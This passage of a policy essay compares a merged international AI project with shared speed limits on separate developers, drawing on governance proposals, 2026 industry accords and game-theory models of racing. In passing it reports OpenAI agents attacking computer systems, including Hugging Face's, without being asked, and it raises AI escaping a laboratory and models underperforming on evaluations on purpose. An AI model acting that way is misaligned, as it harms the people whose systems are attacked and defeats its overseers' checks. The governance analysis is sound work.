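A speed limit in the project's own charter would also defeat its members' goal of not depending on American or Chinese AI, because they would remain dependent if they held back while the others continued. They would have much more reason to accept a limit that applied to every developer. Abecassis and colleagues think that having their own frontier models would give the members more influence over such international rules. The project might therefore eventually help to slow AI development, but it would first have to build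 models that compete with the American and Chinese ones.

### Who could lift the limits

The most serious criticism of charter limits is that a body able to set a limit can usually lift it. The consortium is the clearest case, because it would choose the threshold for everyone else, approve the national regulators below that threshold, maintain the emergency system for shutting down AI, and develop the most powerful models itself. Member countries would meet at least once a year to discuss the threshold, but Miotti leaves the final decision with the consortium.

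Some critics think the consortium's exemption undermines the whole idea. If a run just above the threshold is safe, they argue, other countries will want to do it too. But the consortium shouldn't do it either unless someone can be sure it is safe, because a dangerous AI could escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company. Supporters can answer that the consortium would have better security and no competitors, and would stop if it couldn't prove its models safe. Safety would then depend on whether the consortium judged its own proof correctly.

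The members may also want the project to move quickly because it promises them new medicines, scientific discoveries and eventually a share of enormous economic gains. Brundage would release useful products and discoveries during the first two steps so that governments keep supporting the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with narrow systems for science, such as successors to AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. These early results could relieve the pressure for a while, but they might also convince governments that more capable models would bring even greater benefits.

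Private money could increase the pressure to accelerate. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and access to its models to make it more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. But shareholders usually want growth and would lose money whenever the project paused. Belfield's partnership has the same problem, because it needs the willing help of companies that expect to profit from frontier AI.

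One remedy is to make a limit harder to lift than to impose. Brundage suggests requiring wider consent for the most important decisions, as with amendments to the American constitution. Suppose seven members vote independently and each has an 80% chance of wanting to lift a limit. They would lift it 97% of the time if a simple majority were enough, but only 21% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. In MacAskill's project, the United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could lift on its own any limit that needed only a simple majority.

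A country with a secret AI project could also abuse a veto by repeatedly blocking the joint project until its own caught up. Brundage would therefore give some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no company or national project to protect. They would still depend on the joint project's staff for technical advice.

Another remedy is to separate the developer from the body that sets its limits. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a separate laboratory for joint research. Only the laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, but it would have no general exemption, and would have to wait for adequate safety measures before developing systems in the most dangerous category. The council could still change the categories, but researchers who wanted to go faster could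 not change them themselves.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes giving every participating state the means to intervene. The joint body could cut off access to the chips and models it controls. States could monitor the body, use a collective off-switch and, in extreme cases, act alone. These powers would make it much harder for the project's leaders to lift a limit quietly. But a state acting alone might have to sabotage or attack the project, and a state that had fallen behind might do so for its own advantage.

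Members might eventually be able to enforce their agreement through the chips. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which chips can't begin a large training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. Belfield intends it mainly to prevent misuse of diverted chips, but members could also use it to veto large runs in their own project. It would be stronger than a promise in a charter because no government could start a run alone. However, engineers still have to develop the hardware and build it into new chips, so a project that pooled today's chips would start without it. The approval requirement would also have to cover experiments and reinforcement learning, or the project could keep advancing through work that didn't need approval.

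Supporters can point out that separate companies' limits are also easy to lift. Miotti criticises the companies' voluntary safety policies because they let a company break its own rules if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. A joint project with no serious competitor would not have that excuse. Brundage thinks even a fairly reckless joint project might be safer than continuing as before, because its members would at least have prepared together. That depends on whether they do the security and safety work before they start scaling, and a government in a hurry could scale first.

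## Ending the race without merging the developers

If the members of a joint project can agree on a speed limit, governments could also impose one on developers that stay separate. A shared limit would remove much of the reason to race without giving anyone more chips. In Gan's model, it slows the labs as much as a lone project would slow itself. The case for a merger then depends on whether separate developers would obey the limit, because each could still gain by secretly breaking it. By December 2026, the leading American companies had endorsed slowing down in principle, but the one agreement they had signed set no limit on speed.

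### Four ways to slow every company at once

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for the American government. The first and simplest is a temporary pause, in which the government would order companies to use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones. This would only be a stopgap, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

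The second option sets minimum shares of each company's compute for outside customers and safety research. For example, at least 70% could go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, since either could make the compute used to serve customers a hidden part of training. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check that it complied.

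The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of work done with the 25% of compute, with a few exceptions, so that no one has to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be paying for improvements its competitors could also use. But researchers might avoid testing their company's newest methods for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

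Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the minimum shares, this would allow faster progress while models are weak and slow it more when they are strong. The public would probably get each new model before its developer could use it for research. The rule has the largest effect if AI is speeding up its own development, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose the rule.

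The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow each one a 1% risk per month. In the example behind Gan's baseline, with three companies and an 18-month takeoff period, the AI Futures Project hopes to cut the risk from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would have a combined risk of 42%. But a limit that works should also lengthen the takeoff period, and over 30 months the combined risk would reach 60%. To keep it at 40%, the government would have to allow each company less than 0.6% a month.

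The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive limits should begin now, but all favour trying out milder limits immediately.

### The same limits with and without a merger

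Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what the minimum shares would do. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capabilities research would. That makes the effective research share 10%. The figures below are new calculations for three equal labs, with the limits starting at the beginning of the takeoff period.

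| Arrangement | Effective research share | Takeoff period (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 |
| Three separate labs under the minimum shares | 10% | 28 |
| One merged project under the same minimum shares | 10% | 21 |
| One merged project with a tighter limit | 3.3% | 28 |

If the merged project and the separate labs are limited to the same percentage of their chips, the merged project finishes seven months sooner, because 10% of its chips is three times as many as 10% of one lab's. It would need a limit three times as strict to take as long as the separate labs. A common rule for separate labs also avoids the jump in compute from merging, which could bring the takeoff period forward by about four months.

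With a 10% research share, the separate labs' chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 51% if they keep giving 5% of their compute to safety. If they gave 25% instead, the chance would fall to roughly one in four under Gan's learning formula, provided that published safety research is as useful as private research.

The AI Futures Project thinks a purely American rule could give the world at most an extra year or so before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could give it years or even decades. American limits would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less advanced ones to copy or steal.

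### Sharing the research but keeping the companies

The most detailed plan for an international rule is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan's first two principles are to prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research and to make all frontier research public, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Most of the remaining progress would come from more chips, while governments held back better algorithms.

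Plan A makes research public, which pools the developers' methods as a merger would but leaves their chips and staff where they are. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post about the scenario, quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning on the job. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits all over the world notice quickly. The AI Futures Project expects public research to make cheating easier to detect, widen the debate about safety and discourage capability research, since nobody could keep an advantage from it.

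One danger of publishing everything, raised by a commenter on the announcement, is that researchers could find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter proposed restricting the knowledge to people with security clearances and placing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could secretly use it. Members of a joint project that shared its methods only among themselves could do the same.

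Companies would also resist publishing all their research. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee says full publication would be very hard to achieve because it would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead. The employee expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see what the public can't.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, such as whether the Chinese company may continue its research. The last resort is "mutually assured compute destruction", which puts both sides' chips at risk and is meant to deter either side from breaking the deal. In the comments, a defender of the plan replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and asked critics to suggest a better one. A merger would have a governing board to settle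 such disputes, although the board could also decide to go faster.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two sides could check each other's compliance. Plan A needs governments to account for about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, using inspection systems that mostly don't exist yet. Even if they succeeded, about 1% would remain unaccounted for. One per cent of the chips operating at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 160,000 H100s, far more than a developer with Anthropic's methods would need to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months. Counting chips alone won't reveal every dangerous project, so the plan also needs some control over research.

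### A halt, and inspectors instead of a laboratory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes stopping the race altogether. The halt might last decades, and a council of the United States and China would lead it. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did. Other countries would therefore have to join or face sanctions, and members could disrupt a project that refused to stop.

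The treaty would cap training runs and ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science but see no alternative, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, and a single discovery can cut it by more than that. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the requirement by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that the smaller training runs still allowed used only approved methods.

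Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project as an alternative but reject it for now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence. They suggest that the conditions for ending the halt could include creating a carefully monitored global project and having a field of alignment research with years of success behind it. On this plan, pooling would come last, when the added speed would do much less harm.

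Others want an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has checked since the late 1950s that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't compete with their operators. Supporters of this model argue that the main problem in AI safety is a lack of enforcement, which another laboratory wouldn't fix. They also think creating an agency would be much easier than merging rival companies. Countries could first agree on what no developer may do, then have the agency check compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty came to rely on the IAEA.

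The IAEA's record also shows the limits of inspection. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. AI would be harder to police in one respect, because a thief can copy an algorithm or a trained model in minutes, whereas making bomb material takes large plants. But a joint project that banned competitors would also need inspectors, because AI is so easy to copy.

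### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

Support for slowing down grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular speed limit or a merger.

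Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

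The essay sets out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei warned that some of the second step would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

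Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, but it could help with a later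 limit because evaluators inside the companies would be the ones checking compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thinks a complete halt is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

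Mowshowitz says OpenAI also wants to pace development, but a limit on capability requires an agreed way to measure it. The AI Futures Project would use a broad index of results from tests, some of them secret, and have auditors look for models that underperform on purpose.

### Whether rivals would keep to a common rule

Supporters of a merger reply that a rule leaves the rivals in place, and each of them would gain by secretly breaking it. An article in Lawfare makes this argument about a promise by the United States and China to share their best models, since either country could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. It proposes merging two of the most successful American and Chinese labs, so that both countries would always have access to the best AI in the world.

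The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied how far rivals can restrain each other without merging. They note that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Development adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while using existing technology is safe. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they never race forever as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. But they always go at least as far as a firm whose rival had never started.

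In the paper's examples, a merger adds a lot of safety only if being ahead is very valuable. In one, better technology lowers the firms' costs in an ordinary market. By the paper's formulas, a lone firm has taken a 23% total chance of disaster by the time it stops, and two rivals take at most 25%. In another, the firms compete directly for shares of a prize, and the corresponding figures are 44% and 78% with one set of the paper's values.

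If firms take a long time to detect whether a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival will probably never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

In their other paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full-speed development, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on λ, an average measure of how dangerous it is to race:

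- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the firms are in the middle range. Each can expect total profits of 0.400 times its current yearly rate if both keep to the safe pace, and 0.345 times if both race. A firm that slows down while its rival races can expect only 0.340 times. Both firms would therefore prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down alone, which is roughly what Hassabis and Amodei said.

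Hidden progress weakens this cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only when they reach the public. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival can respond. With the same values and a constant level of danger, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and almost 0.417 if the rival notices very late. Keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.400, so the agreement survives only if the rival detects cheating soon enough. Outside evaluators who see unreleased models could make that possible. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, the agreement can survive any delay in detection.

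These results support the proponents' worry about moderate dangers, but they apply to firms that restrain themselves voluntarily. A government could make cheating less attractive by fining firms that cheated or taking away their chips. No government sits above the United States and China, so the models fit an agreement between them better than a domestic rule.

The joint lab in the Lawfare article has the same problem, because either government could still start a separate lab after the merger. The joint lab reassures its members only while it stays at the frontier, so if one member suspected the other of running a secret project, the lab would have to speed up to stay ahead of it.

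### Checking compliance and reaching agreement

A merger would make some checks easier because staff from every member could work in the same buildings and see how the project used its chips, whereas a common rule would require auditors in each company. But a merger would still need to find secret projects, including those run by its own members, which is harder and takes the same chip records, inspections and intelligence work as it would under a common rule.

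Checking compliance looks manageable within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the minimum shares, although it would prefer embedded auditors. It expects governments to need new hardware to check compliance between countries, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips. It suggests that an international pause with no preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips, because nobody could verify a milder limit in time.

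A domestic rule is also much easier to agree on. The American government could impose one without the consent of China or the companies, though some versions might need Congress to act. Owners would keep their companies, and nobody would have to decide what each lab was worth, who would run a combined project or where to put it. An international rule would need at least one more government to agree, and probably many more later, but it would still avoid most of the bargaining over money, jobs and votes that delayed ITER.

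Governments could start a rule easily, but they could also drop it easily. The companies would still have their own staff and chips, and the AI Futures Project worries that the overhang from a long slowdown could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. A merged project would be harder to break up, especially if its members had moved their chips and researchers to shared sites. That permanence would be useful if the project were cautious, but dangerous otherwise.

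Governments could slow the separate developers first and merge them later if cheating proved too hard to detect. The auditors and chip records used to enforce the slowdown would then help the joint project find competitors outside it.
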